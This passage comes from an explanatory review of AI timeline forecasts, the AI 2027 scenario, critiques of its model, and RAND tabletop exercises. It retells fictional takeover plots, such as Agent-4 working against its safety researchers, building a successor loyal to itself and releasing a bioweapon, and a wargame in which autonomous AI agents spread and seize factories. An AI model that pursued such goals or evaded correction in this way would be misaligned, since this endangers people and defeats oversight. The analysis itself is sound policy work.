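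These grades can be unstable. In February, the speedup that AI gives to AI research was well behind the scenario's schedule. One of the scenario's authors explained in a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts that this was mostly because the team had lowered its estimate of the initial speedup. Then METR reported on Anthropic in November. Most of the report's key evidence was redacted, but Lifland and colleagues used the report to calculate that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario, which made this measure the scenario's most striking success.

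Outsiders have reached different verdicts. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that everything the scenario had predicted for August 2025 had essentially happened by the end of September, about one month late. The scenario was only five months old in August, so events took six months to cover five months of predictions, which is 83% of the predicted pace. That is faster than 65%, but by less than a one-month delay suggests. The reviewer also acknowledged that these were the easiest predictions to verify.

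In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam objects to the measures because METR's tasks are tidier than real research. He compared the forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google about how their own staff use AI. At OpenAI, he found, the length of real tasks that AI could complete with 80% reliability grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would predict. If he is right, a scenario can be on pace by METR's measure but well ahead of what AI can do in real work. His argument uses little or no data from Anthropic, which had not released comparable detail, whereas METR found the acceleration at Anthropic, so both findings could be true.

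### Benchmark forecasts

At the start of 2025, AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, invited people to predict the year's AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, an analysis done with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, compares those predictions with what happened. Respondents expected the best SWE-bench score to reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached only 81%. They underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two.

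The Forecasting Research Institute, by contrast, concluded in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert on its own panel is substantially underestimating progress in AI capabilities. For instance, the median expert in its spring survey expected an 80% time horizon of only 3.4 hours by the end of the year, but METR published one of 3.1 hours before the survey had closed.

This is a reason to move the panel's date of 2050 earlier, but how much earlier is unclear, because a panelist could badly underestimate progress on software and still be right about other professions.

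### Kokotajlo's dates since *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo has published enough forecasts for outsiders to track how his timelines have changed, though he has not always forecast the same milestone. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) collects his statements up to January 2026. In the table, AGI means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

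| Date of statement | Milestone | Kokotajlo's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | Median 2028 |
| August 2025 | AGI | Median end of 2029 |
| November 2025 | AGI | Around 2030 |
| January 2026 | AGI | Median December 2030 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Median late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 |
| April 2026 | AGI | About 1.5 years earlier than in January, so roughly mid-2029 |
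| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029 |
| September 2026 | AI does all AI research | About 50% by the end of 2028 |
| 10 November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| 27 November 2026 | AI research fully automated | Slightly more likely than not in 2027 |

Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2028 in February 2025, and it shifted about two and a half years later over the following year. In November 2025 he said that things seemed to be going somewhat slower than the scenario. By April 2026 he had reversed more than half of that shift. Kokotajlo and colleagues said the main reason was faster progress in coding, and added that some company researchers they respected kept predicting automated AI research even sooner than they did. The last row comes from a conversation with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, published in *AI researchers debate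 what we should do next* (Patel, 2026).

The dates in the last column are not directly comparable. The late-2029 date from January 2026 is for an automated coder, which should come before AGI, so it was not more aggressive than the December 2030 date beside it. Until August 2026, the team had also not been clear about whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down, and some members had assumed that they did not. The team then decided to assume no slowdown, which may have made some forecasters' dates a little earlier without any news about AI.

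### The dispute over the original model

The most detailed technical criticism of the team's forecasts was *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025), published in June 2025 by a pseudonymous computational physicist. He examined the assumptions and code behind the scenario's dates. The program was roughly 300 lines long, short enough for one outsider to check in his spare time.

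Much of the critique, according to *The practical value of flawed models*, concerns the superexponential curve, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last. The date at which such a curve becomes infinite doesn't depend on the current horizon. If the first doubling takes four months and each one after that takes 10% less time, an AI that can manage one-second tasks today and an AI that can manage one-day tasks would both reach an infinite horizon in 40 months. On an ordinary exponential with four-month doublings, an AI with a horizon a thousand times shorter would need ten more doublings, or another 40 months, to reach the same point. A forecast that starts from a measurement of today's AI should change noticeably if the measurement changes.

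If the curve also held in the past, each earlier doubling would have been slower, and the one ten doublings ago would have taken almost three times as long as the current one. But the ten or so doublings in METR's original trend came at a fairly steady rate. Progress has been faster since 2024, though a single change of speed could explain that as well as continuous acceleration could.

How much a poor match with past data matters depends on what the curve is for. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* argues that titotal demands too close a match throughout the critique, although it welcomes the attempt to find gaps. If the acceleration will start later, once AIs learn to plan and to recover from mistakes, it need not appear in the old data. But then the old data can't support that prediction either, and the forecast date depends on an argument about how AIs will learn.

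Lifland checked the critique for errors before titotal published it, and had already released an updated model on 8 June. In titotal's view, the update answered some of the objections, but most still stood. The team conceded that its modelling might have significant flaws, but defended publishing the least bad model it could make, arguing that this let readers see where the dates came from and let people like titotal criticise them. In July, Lifland moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model.

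The team also acknowledged that a graph it had shared showed the wrong trajectory for time horizons. This error affected the grading. By early 2026, the measured 80% horizon had grown at 0.66 times the pace of the line on the faulty graph, but at 1.04 times the pace of a typical model run that reached a superhuman coder (a somewhat stronger version of the automated coder) in March 2027.

The team's December 2025 model still allows the curve. By August 2026, though, the team listed the disagreement over superexponential growth among the "huge weaknesses" of forecasting from time horizons, which is one reason it now prefers coding uplift. titotal seems to have been right that the argument depended far too much on the curve. This doesn't show that the dates were too early, because a few months of data that fit the model's trajectory would also fit several other curves. The team returned to 2027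 in November because of METR's findings at Anthropic, not because anybody had confirmed the original model.

Lifland had never fully trusted that model. Its median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman coder was December 2028, but he set his own at 2030. In August he wrote that he was glad he had made that adjustment.

### Older predictions and better signals

People have predicted human-level AI since the 1950s, and the early predictions failed. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 95 dated predictions and found that more than a third put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction. That is near enough to be interesting but far enough away that the forecaster is unlikely to be questioned about it. They also mistakenly reported that experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts. Katja Grace of AI Impacts pointed out in 2016 that Armstrong and Sotala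 had misread a column in their spreadsheet, and they agreed, but people still repeat the result.

Kokotajlo's forecasts don't follow the 15-to-25-year pattern. In 2018 his median was about 2070, 52 years away. By the end of 2022 it was 2027, between four and five years away, and it has stayed between 2027 and 2030 as those years have approached. He could therefore be shown wrong quite soon, a risk that most of the people in Armstrong and Sotala's sample avoided.

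Sarma and colleagues at RAND rank signals that a decision-maker might use, placing compute trends high and specific arrival dates low. The grading of *AI 2027* fits this ranking, since computing power was among the scenario's most accurate predictions.

The ranking is a judgment, and language models drafted most of the text it appears in, under human direction. The researchers who checked and revised the text found invented citations, outdated facts and overstated claims, and each co-author then reviewed every reference. They saw no sign that the models' errors pushed the analysis in one direction, but said that different models might share blind spots. The ranking is probably best read as a summary of what people in the field have written, which is roughly how RAND describes the whole review.

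### Healthy updating or a false alarm

Forecasters should revise their dates when the evidence changes, so revising is not a fault in itself. It is a problem if the revisions are predictable. If a forecaster moves her date later every year, her audience can guess that she will do it again, and she should have made the whole change at once. Kokotajlo's dates moved later through 2025 and earlier through 2026, which looks more like responding to evidence than habitually postponing the date.

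Forecasts sometimes move later without the forecaster changing her mind. The invented forecaster in the first section gave an 8% chance of AGI in 2027, and her median was the end of 2031. If 2027 passes without AGI and she learns nothing else, she has to spread that 8% over the remaining years, which moves her median to the middle of 2033. A newspaper could accurately report that she had pushed her forecast back by a year and a half.

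The size of the latest revision is harder to excuse. It followed an acceleration that even the team's most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance. Unlikely events do happen, but a result like this usually means the forecaster was too confident. Others also underestimated the acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz noted that METR's own investigators had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher whose estimates the AI Futures Project uses, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year. Mowshowitz thought anyone who made a large update had been ignoring what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying, and he wrote elsewhere that they should have changed their minds months before.

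Officials see much less of this than the forecasters do, and an official who read only the headlines would have read that the danger had receded and then, within a year, that it was almost here. In the winter of 2025–26 the *Guardian* ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The AI Futures Project complained that the *Guardian* and several other papers had implied it was once confident that AGI would arrive in 2027, or had exaggerated the delay by comparing its old most likely year with a new median. It also admitted that it had not displayed the old medians very prominently. Then in November 2026 the military news site Defense One published Croxton (2026), *‘I was seriously wrong’*, whose headline also said that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year".

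This is why the false-alarm objection is serious. If an official persuades her ministry to spend money and political favours on an emergency plan for 2027 and the year passes quietly, she will find it harder to get a hearing in 2029, when the warning may be correct. Her colleagues will also remember whose forecast she relied on. Kokotajlo rates full automation of AI research in 2027 as "slightly more likely than not", which leaves almost an even chance that it won't happen that year. A quiet 2027 would therefore not prove his forecast wrong, but it might damage his reputation in government.

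The November alarm is also hard for outsiders to assess. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) described the people raising it as a small community whose premises are hotly contested, and said most of them still thought the most extreme dangers were years, not months, away. A sceptic of the intelligence explosion complained that METR's heavily redacted report was "missing too much", and Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, agreed that the debate urgently needed more and better evidence.

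But waiting until the forecasters stop revising is also risky, because the largest recent error was to expect too little progress. An official who relaxed in January 2026 because the forecast date had moved to 2030 would have had less time to prepare than she thought. She can also plan without deciding which forecaster is right. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. According to Patel, the two agreed that the world needs a plan in either case.

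Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments tie their plans to events instead of dates. For example, an agency could decide in advance to reassess its assumptions when AI can complete weeks-long software projects on its own, or when AI systems do more than half of AI research. The agency could then ignore most revisions to the forecasts, but it would need to know when one of these events had happened. AI companies hold much of the evidence about how far AI research has been automated, and METR could see Anthropic's only with the company's permission.

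## How a scenario is written

An official who accepts that AI might take over AI research in 2027 still has to work out what would happen next, who would know about it and what her government could do. Forecasters write scenarios to help her. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a single future almost month by month, from mid-2025 to the arrival of superintelligence. The Centre for Future Generations used a very different method for a set of scenarios it finished at about the same time.

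### Kokotajlo's first attempt

Kokotajlo had already published a scenario, *What 2026 looks like*, in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It covered the next five years, and he wrote it for a workshop on short stories about AI. He wrote an account of 2022, then wrote 2023 as if everything in that account had happened, and continued this way to 2026. He objected that in most stories the author picks an ending and arranges the events to reach it, which is not how real events unfold.

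He found the work humbling. He had to make up many details, and he sometimes kept an event that struck him as implausible because he couldn't think of a more plausible one. He expected the real world to diverge from the story quickly. He wrote that anyone who held this against him should produce an equally detailed and more accurate story written in 2021. That is a fair way to compare forecasters, but it doesn't help a reader decide how much to trust any of them.

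The story's predictions held up well. It anticipated AIs that reason at length before they answer, sweeping US controls on chip exports, and training runs that cost more than $100 million. Astral Codex Ten also lists clear misses. The export controls came in late 2022 instead of mid-2024, AI beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy three years earlier than predicted, and the expected rise in AI propaganda didn't happen.

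Kokotajlo stopped at 2026 because he found 2027 difficult to write. In his unfinished draft of that year, AI takes over the world. He later explained in a comment that his median estimate for AGI at the time was about 2029. He suspected that many readers who thought AGI was more than 20 years away had found the story plausible without noticing what it implied about the year after it ended.

### Drafting *AI 2027*

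Kokotajlo wrote the content of *AI 2027* with his colleagues Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, using his old method. They wrote the period up to mid-2025, asked what would happen next, wrote that, and kept going until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and started again, many times. Starting again is a useful check because an early choice shapes everything after it, and a new draft with a different choice can show whether the ending depended on it.

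Kokotajlo and colleagues also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play governments and companies, and on comments from more than 100 readers, including dozens of AI governance experts and dozens of technical experts. FutureSearch, a forecasting group, made its own predictions of the milestones and of AI companies' revenue. On publication, the team offered $100 to anyone who found an error, at least $250 to anyone who changed the team's mind about an important forecast, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario, according to the AI Futures Project.

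The team published five research supplements with the story. They cover how much computing power each company and country will have, when AI will automate coding, how quickly superintelligence will follow, what goals the AIs might develop, and how easily spies could steal them. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, volunteered to rewrite the story in a livelier style.

In the first ending the team reached, AI kills everyone. The team then added a second ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point. The AI Futures Project explains in a footnote that this ending was harder to write because this time the team was trying to reach a good outcome from a difficult situation. By the standard Kokotajlo set in 2021, that makes the hopeful ending a story written backwards, which deserves less weight as a forecast. The team says neither ending is a recommendation.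 It made its recommendation later, in *AI 2040: Plan A*.

### The plot

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional company that leads the American AI industry, and DeepCent, its Chinese rival. OpenBrain builds AI agents to speed up its own research, and in early 2027 China steals one of them, Agent-2. By September OpenBrain has Agent-4, which does AI research better than any human, and its safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them. Somebody leaks their memo to the press, and a committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. In the "race" ending the committee keeps using it, because DeepCent is only two months behind. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4, the US government deploys the successor widely, and once the AIs have enough robots they release a bioweapon that kills all humans. In the "slowdown" ending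 the US combines its leading AI projects, brings in outside researchers and switches to AIs whose reasoning people can read. The resulting superintelligence obeys the committee, which gains control over humanity's future and uses that power largely for good.

### From automated coding to the White House

The plot depends on a causal chain in which AI automates coding, this speeds up AI research, and the pace of research forces the government to act. The scenario supports the early links much better than the later ones.

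In the scenario AI 2027, an AI called Agent-3 automates coding in March 2027. AI 2027 bases this date on METR's trend in time horizons, with an allowance for the gap between METR's tasks and real work. OpenBrain, the fictional company that develops Agent-3, then runs 200,000 copies of it, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed. OpenBrain's algorithms improve only four times as fast as before, because research also requires good judgment about what to try and enough chips to run experiments.

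The effect on overall progress is smaller still. The authors estimate that about half of past progress came from better algorithms and half from more computing power. If algorithmic progress becomes four times as fast and computing power keeps growing at the same rate, overall progress becomes 2.5 times as fast, which they round to roughly two.

The authors arrived at these numbers in different ways, though the numbers look equally precise. They calculated the number of copies from OpenBrain's chip supply and the model's likely size. In a footnote they call the factor of four an "uncertain best guess", though they give their reasons for it in a supplement.

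The factor then grows quickly, according to the AI Futures Project's *Summary*:

| Milestone | Date in the race ending | Speed of algorithmic progress, compared with no AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 4 times |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | 25 times |
| Superintelligent AI researcher, vastly better than the best human | November 2027 | 250 times |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | 2,000 times |

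The forecasters calculated the time between two milestones by estimating how long people would need without AI help, then shortening that estimate to account for the help. For example, if AI speeds up the work by an average factor of ten between March and August (an invented figure), those five months produce 50 months of ordinary progress. If the factor stays at four, the same work takes just over a year, and the superhuman AI researcher arrives in spring 2028. Nobody has measured how long people would take to build a superhuman AI researcher on their own, so the model's output is only as good as the forecasters' estimates. The forecasters also say that if the superhuman coder arrived late, they would expect the later steps to take longer too, because the delay would suggest that the whole problem was harder than they had thought.

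In the scenario, faster research affects politics through secrecy. OpenBrain keeps its best models for its own use, so the gap between those models and the ones outsiders have seen widens every month. OpenBrain briefs officials on Agent-2 in February 2027, and AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities, but the President decides against nationalising the company. By August the White House can see that AIs are doing most of the research. Officials draw up plans to seize rival companies' data centres for OpenBrain, which would raise its share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%. They also ask the Pentagon for plans to attack data centres in China. After the leak in October, the government sets up its joint committee with OpenBrain. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue.

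The compute supplement supports the scenario's shares of computing power, and the security supplement supports its claim that China could steal a model. The rest, including the President's decision and the vote, comes from the authors' judgment rather than modeling. They sometimes say so, as when they describe one military contract in detail and add that they chose something specific "for the sake of concreteness".

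The team's own exercises also show how uncertain the government's response is. They start in April 2027 in the story, because the team considered this the last point that felt anywhere close to a "robust prediction". From there, governments sometimes do very little and the leading company ends up with the power, and a few games have ended in a world war. The leak, the committee and both endings, which are the parts readers are most likely to remember, all come after the last point the team considered close to robust.

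### The Centre for Future Generations' method

The Centre for Future Generations began with 25 factors that could change major decisions about AI, then cut them to nine by dropping those that were mostly causes or consequences of others. The nine include whether AI can speed up AI research as a whole at least threefold, whether anyone has a reliable way to align very capable systems, and whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, agree to binding limits.

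The team treated each of the nine factors as a yes-or-no question, which gives 512 possible combinations. It then discarded combinations it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For instance, it ruled out a full US–China arms race in a world where AI can't automate research, because it thought governments would not treat AI as urgent enough. It grouped the remaining combinations into about ten stories, each written year by year.

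The stories fall into five families. In "Plateau", progress slows. In "Big AI", it continues steadily in the hands of a few companies. In "Diplomacy", a major AI incident slows development. "Arms Race" follows the rivalry between the US and China, and "Takeoff" resembles *AI 2027*.

Twenty outside experts commented on the drafts in writing and in online discussions. The centre chose experts with no direct industry affiliation and revised the scenarios in response to their comments. The first draft of "Arms Race" ended in open conflict, but some experts thought a long standoff was also possible, so the published version has both endings. Two of the experts were Kokotajlo and Lifland, so the feedback was not fully independent of *AI 2027*. The centre also credited *What 2026 looks like* as an influence and used the AI Futures Project's compute forecast as an upper bound for its own estimates,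 so any error in that forecast may have carried over.

The centre decided against giving each scenario a probability. Readers can't safely infer probabilities from the number of scenarios of each type, because the team also chose scenarios for their relevance to policy. For example, the team left out a future in which powerful AI models are freely available and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It thought futures with misuse were more useful to policymakers, though it did not consider this one unlikely.

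### One path or several

A single detailed path can show an official how decisions in different places affect one another. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has agreed to share its models with the UK's AI Security Institute before deployment. But the agreement defines deployment as release outside the company, so OpenBrain uses Agent-3 internally for months without the UK government knowing. An official who reads this can check how her own agreements define deployment. The Centre for Future Generations deliberately left out much of this kind of detail to cover a wider range of possibilities.

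A detailed path with dates can also turn out to be wrong, which is why people have been able to grade *AI 2027*. Nobody can grade the centre's scenarios in the same way, because there are about ten of them, without probabilities, and one will probably resemble whatever happens.

But an official who has read only *AI 2027* may prepare for only one future. In one of the centre's "Plateau" scenarios, an enormous training run in 2027 gives disappointing results and companies stop building larger models. An emergency law drafted for *AI 2027* would do little good there and might do harm. An official who reads several scenarios can look for measures that help in most of them, such as better security at AI companies, but she may also pick the scenario that best supports what she already wanted to do.

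### Long stories are improbable

Suppose a scenario consists of ten events, each with an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance that all ten happen is 0.8^10, or about 11%. At 90% each, it is about 35%. *AI 2027* contains far more than ten events, and many of them are much less likely than 80%, so the chance that the whole scenario comes true is practically zero.

Readers can easily overestimate the probability of a detailed scenario, because added details make a story easier to imagine but less probable. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this effect on professional forecasters in 1982. They asked one group how likely it was that the US and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year, and another how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and such a break would follow. The second group gave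 the higher probability, even though an invasion followed by a break cannot be more likely than a break for any reason.

Kokotajlo and colleagues accept much of this. They call their story "one of many possible futures" and compare the task to predicting how a third world war would go. They consider the task impossible but still worth attempting, and point out that the US military games out a war over Taiwan for the same reason.

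A better defence is that few decisions depend on the whole story. "AI 2027" describes thieves who copy Agent-2 in 25 pieces, from 25 servers, in under two hours. It will almost certainly not happen like that. But an official deciding whether to pay for better security needs the probability that some country steals some powerful model. This could be 40% even if the paper's version has almost no chance, because many different stories include a theft and their probabilities add up.

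This defence doesn't cover conclusions that depend on a particular chain of events. AI can kill everyone in the way the race ending describes only if it automates research, progress accelerates sharply, the AIs develop hostile goals, people fail to correct them, and someone puts them in charge anyway. If each step has an 80% chance given the earlier ones, the chance of all five is 33%. If each has a 50% chance, it falls to 3%. A sensible way to read a scenario is to estimate the probability of each step the conclusion depends on, given the earlier ones, and ignore the other details.

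### The year in the title

Many readers took the title as the authors' median date for AGI. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median was 2028, and Lifland's and Larsen's were both 2031, according to Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which the three co-wrote. On 22 November 2025, the team added a note to the scenario's home page saying that 2027 had been its mode, not its median.

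The authors were partly to blame for the confusion. Alexander announced the scenario under the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", but that same week Kokotajlo told a New York Times columnist that the team predicted AIs "better than humans at everything by the end of 2027 or so". The column, reprinted in The Star as *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), gave readers no reason to think the scenario's title meant anything else.

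Even after the note, several newspapers reported results based on Lifland's estimates as Kokotajlo's, according to the AI Futures Project. The team's website had displayed those results by default when the team released a new model. The team has since made Kokotajlo's estimates the default.

Setting a scenario in the most likely year is reasonable, because the story needs a date and people would be least prepared for an early one. But most people will read only the title, which gave a date without a probability.

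### The charge of fiction

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises claims about AI progress, was one of the reviewers of *AI 2027* and has called it fiction. According to a comment on titotal's critique, the team sent him the full draft with the background research.

The scenario's companies, memo and vote are invented. The Times columnist called the result "rigorously researched science fiction" and meant it fairly kindly, but he saw two risks in the form. A measured forecast can drift into apocalyptic fantasy, and a writer who needs a dramatic story may neglect dull outcomes, such as one in which AI mostly behaves as intended.

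Ali Farhadi, who runs the Allen Institute for AI, made a more serious criticism when he told the columnist that the forecast didn't seem to be "grounded in scientific evidence". This is too broad for the parts about computing power and coding, where the authors showed their sources and calculations and made predictions that people have since checked. It is much fairer for the parts about politics and the AIs' goals, since the authors themselves say researchers have no consensus on what goals early AGIs would have.

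Because the scenario is written as fiction, readers can't tell which details are based on a calculation unless they open the footnotes. Alexander describes a committee vote as vividly as a data centre.

### The case that AI is a normal technology

The most developed alternative to *AI 2027*, an essay called *AI as Normal Technology*, came out in the same month. In it, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the world over decades and that people will remain in control of it. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so they don't mean that AI is unimportant.

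Narayanan and Kapoor's strongest argument is about learning. AI companies test their systems on tasks that are easy to score, and a system can beat every human on such a test without being able to do the job the test is supposed to represent. To learn the rest of the job, the system has to work in real organisations, fail in unexpected ways, and improve. More chips can't speed this up much, because a hospital needs months or years to find out whether a new way of treating patients is safe, and it will insist on taking that time where mistakes are dangerous. Automating AI research wouldn't remove the delay, since a million automated researchers would still have to wait for the hospital's results. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts this view, in which progress comes from going back and forth between research and real use, with *AI 2027*, in which a company develops superintelligence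 in relative isolation.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply, disputes six of their claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly, that progress has strict speed limits, and that people can control AI safely without first aligning it. The plot of *AI 2027* also suggests an answer. OpenBrain is the first to use its own automated researchers, so it doesn't need to persuade a hospital to buy them. It can run experiments on its own computers and get the results without waiting for anyone outside the company.

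The disagreement is then about whether an AI that learned to do research inside a company could quickly learn everything else. The Times columnist expected powerful AI soon but doubted that superhuman coders would automatically pick up the other skills they would need. METR's finding in November 2026 that AI had sped up research at Anthropic is evidence for the feedback loop inside a company. It shows much less about whether the resulting AIs can do other jobs, and Ramez Naam's figures on how AI performs on real tasks at OpenAI suggest that AI still does much worse on real work than on tests.

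### What the two sides agree on

In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor explain why it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*. But in July 2025 people from both sides met at a workshop to look for strong disagreements about the near future, and they found none. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who was there, drafted a joint essay, which Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen, Narayanan and Kapoor revised until all of them could sign it. Asterisk published it in November 2025.

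They listed 11 points of agreement. They expected AI to match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years, but wouldn't be very surprised if it still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. They agreed that nobody has solved alignment, that AIs should not control critical systems, and that AI developers should face independent audits and protect whistleblowers. They also agreed that governments need their own technical staff, and that rapid AI progress in secret would be dangerous.

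Some of this agreement is weaker than it looks. Both sides accepted that "strong AGI" would not be a normal technology if it arrived within a decade, but they had defined it as AI that can do virtually everything people can, faster and more cheaply. Anyone could accept that and still think it won't happen. The practical points of agreement are more useful to an official, who can require audits and hire engineers without deciding which side is right. But they don't settle what to do if the audits find something alarming. Narayanan and Kapoor think other forms of control can manage the risk even if alignment fails, while *AI 2027* predicts that such controls will fail as AIs become superhuman.

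All five agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, agreed "only barely", with median forecasts of 2030, 2033 and 2035 respectively. The agreement weakened a year later, when their team forecast a superhuman AI researcher for 2027 unless somebody slowed development. Narayanan and Kapoor have said that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI systems start to improve themselves.

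## How a tabletop exercise works

In a tabletop exercise, participants take roles such as Treasury Secretary or head of an AI company and respond to a crisis that someone else has written. *AI 2027* describes what a fictional President does about a leaked memo, but a participant playing the President has to decide what to do while a dozen other people argue for something else. A facilitator runs the session and, in many designs, decides the result of each move.

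Some people run these exercises to teach participants, for instance about how little time a government might have. Others want to find new ideas, such as a capability that the government lacks and nobody has thought to ask for. An exercise might also help predict what real governments and companies would do. A design that teaches well may predict badly, because a designer who wants to hold players' attention will speed up events and leave out the dull parts.

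### RAND's Day After exercises

RAND used its "Day After" format long before anyone applied it to AGI. According to *Strategic Information Warfare*, RAND led senior national security officials and people from the telecommunications and computer industries through an imaginary information warfare crisis in the 1990s to help them work out what a national strategy should cover.

The AGI version takes two hours, and participants don't have to prepare. Between ten and 16 people usually act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the President in a crisis. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, who convenes the meeting. RAND sets the crisis 12 to 18 months in the future and tells players to assume that politics and technology are otherwise much as they are today. A session goes like this:

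1. An expert briefs the players on the crisis, using invented intelligence reports and public information, and answers their questions.
2. The players discuss what the crisis means for national security, consider options that their imaginary staffs have prepared, and recommend a response to the President.
3. The story jumps forward, usually to something worse. The expert briefs the players again, and they make new recommendations.
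4. The facilitator asks the players what they now think of their first decisions. In some sessions they also discuss what the government could have done before the crisis to prevent it.

RAND writes both turns in advance, so the second crisis happens no matter what the players recommended in the first turn. This makes it easier to compare sessions, but the players never find out whether their advice would have worked.

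Notetakers listen for the questions that decisions depended on, the capabilities players wished they had, and the plans (RAND calls them playbooks) they wished someone had written. Analysts then compare notes from several runs of the same scenario and publish an after-action report. Rich Girven, who works on the exercises, said RAND had run 52 sessions using nine scenarios by about October 2025, when the first of these reports came out. He put the total at more than 1,400 player hours, which works out at 13 or 14 players per session.

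### Two Moonshots

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario about a race with China. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company claims it has already built AGI and asks the government for direct support.

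Players often wanted to help American companies move faster, by investing in them and relaxing energy regulations. They also looked for ways to give the companies sensitive or even classified data. But they disagreed about the main danger. Those who worried most about falling behind China recommended slowing China's progress or accelerating America's, while others worried more about the dangers of AI itself and would have given up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China.

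Players who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage were more willing to consider measures that could destabilise relations with China, and wanted to bypass the government's usual procedures. How much time players thought they had depended on how they defined AGI, as in RAND's 2024 wargames.

The players asked for government staff who could judge technical claims about AI, and for an agreed way of working with AI companies. Their disagreement about how long an AGI lead might last may be more useful than these requests, because analysts can study that question before a crisis so that officials don't have to guess the answer during a two-hour meeting.

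### Robot Insurgency

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario about AI that nobody controls. In the first turn, a cyberattack disrupts vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems in the United States and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack, have spread through computer systems around the world, and are taking control of factories. The agents do not communicate, and their motives are unknown.

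Every group spent part of the first turn trying to work out who had attacked, because the responses they preferred were incompatible:

- If China had done it, the players considered it an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait.
- If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that would ideally include China.
- If AI agents had done it, they wanted China's help immediately, to lock down networks before the agents could spread.

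A government that had just mobilised against China would struggle to ask China for help the next day. The players therefore looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised.

In the second turn, all four groups wanted to attack the agents but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. All four thought cooperation with China was vital. Two groups discussed what to tell the public, and neither could agree whether to encourage civilians to destroy dangerous machines. Some players thought the threat might justify it, while others expected people to wreck equipment the country would need for its recovery.

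Smith and colleagues list seven capabilities and five playbooks that came out of these discussions. These include a team that can quickly analyse an AI model and trace an attack, backups for critical infrastructure, a way to shut down particular kinds of machine with help from the manufacturers, and a back channel to the Chinese government.

All four groups recommended large-scale coordination with companies, foreign governments and civil society, but only one pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the communications networks needed for it. That item on the list is useful even though the other three groups apparently missed it, because an official can now check whether her government has a secure alternative without knowing how often players would think of the problem.

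The after-action report also shows who took part in each run:

| Participants | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |

Analysts from RAND and other research organisations filled 33 of the 50 places. Of the 17 participants with government experience, 11 were in the fourth run, which included no one else. In the third run, nine of the 12 members of the imaginary Principals Committee were junior analysts. Their inexperience matters little for collecting ideas, but a great deal for predicting what a real Principals Committee would do.

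### Officials in Europe

RAND has since published results from larger and more senior groups. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten exercises in which 119 participants faced a pandemic caused by the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. Participants most wanted better biological surveillance, to give earlier warning of an outbreak.

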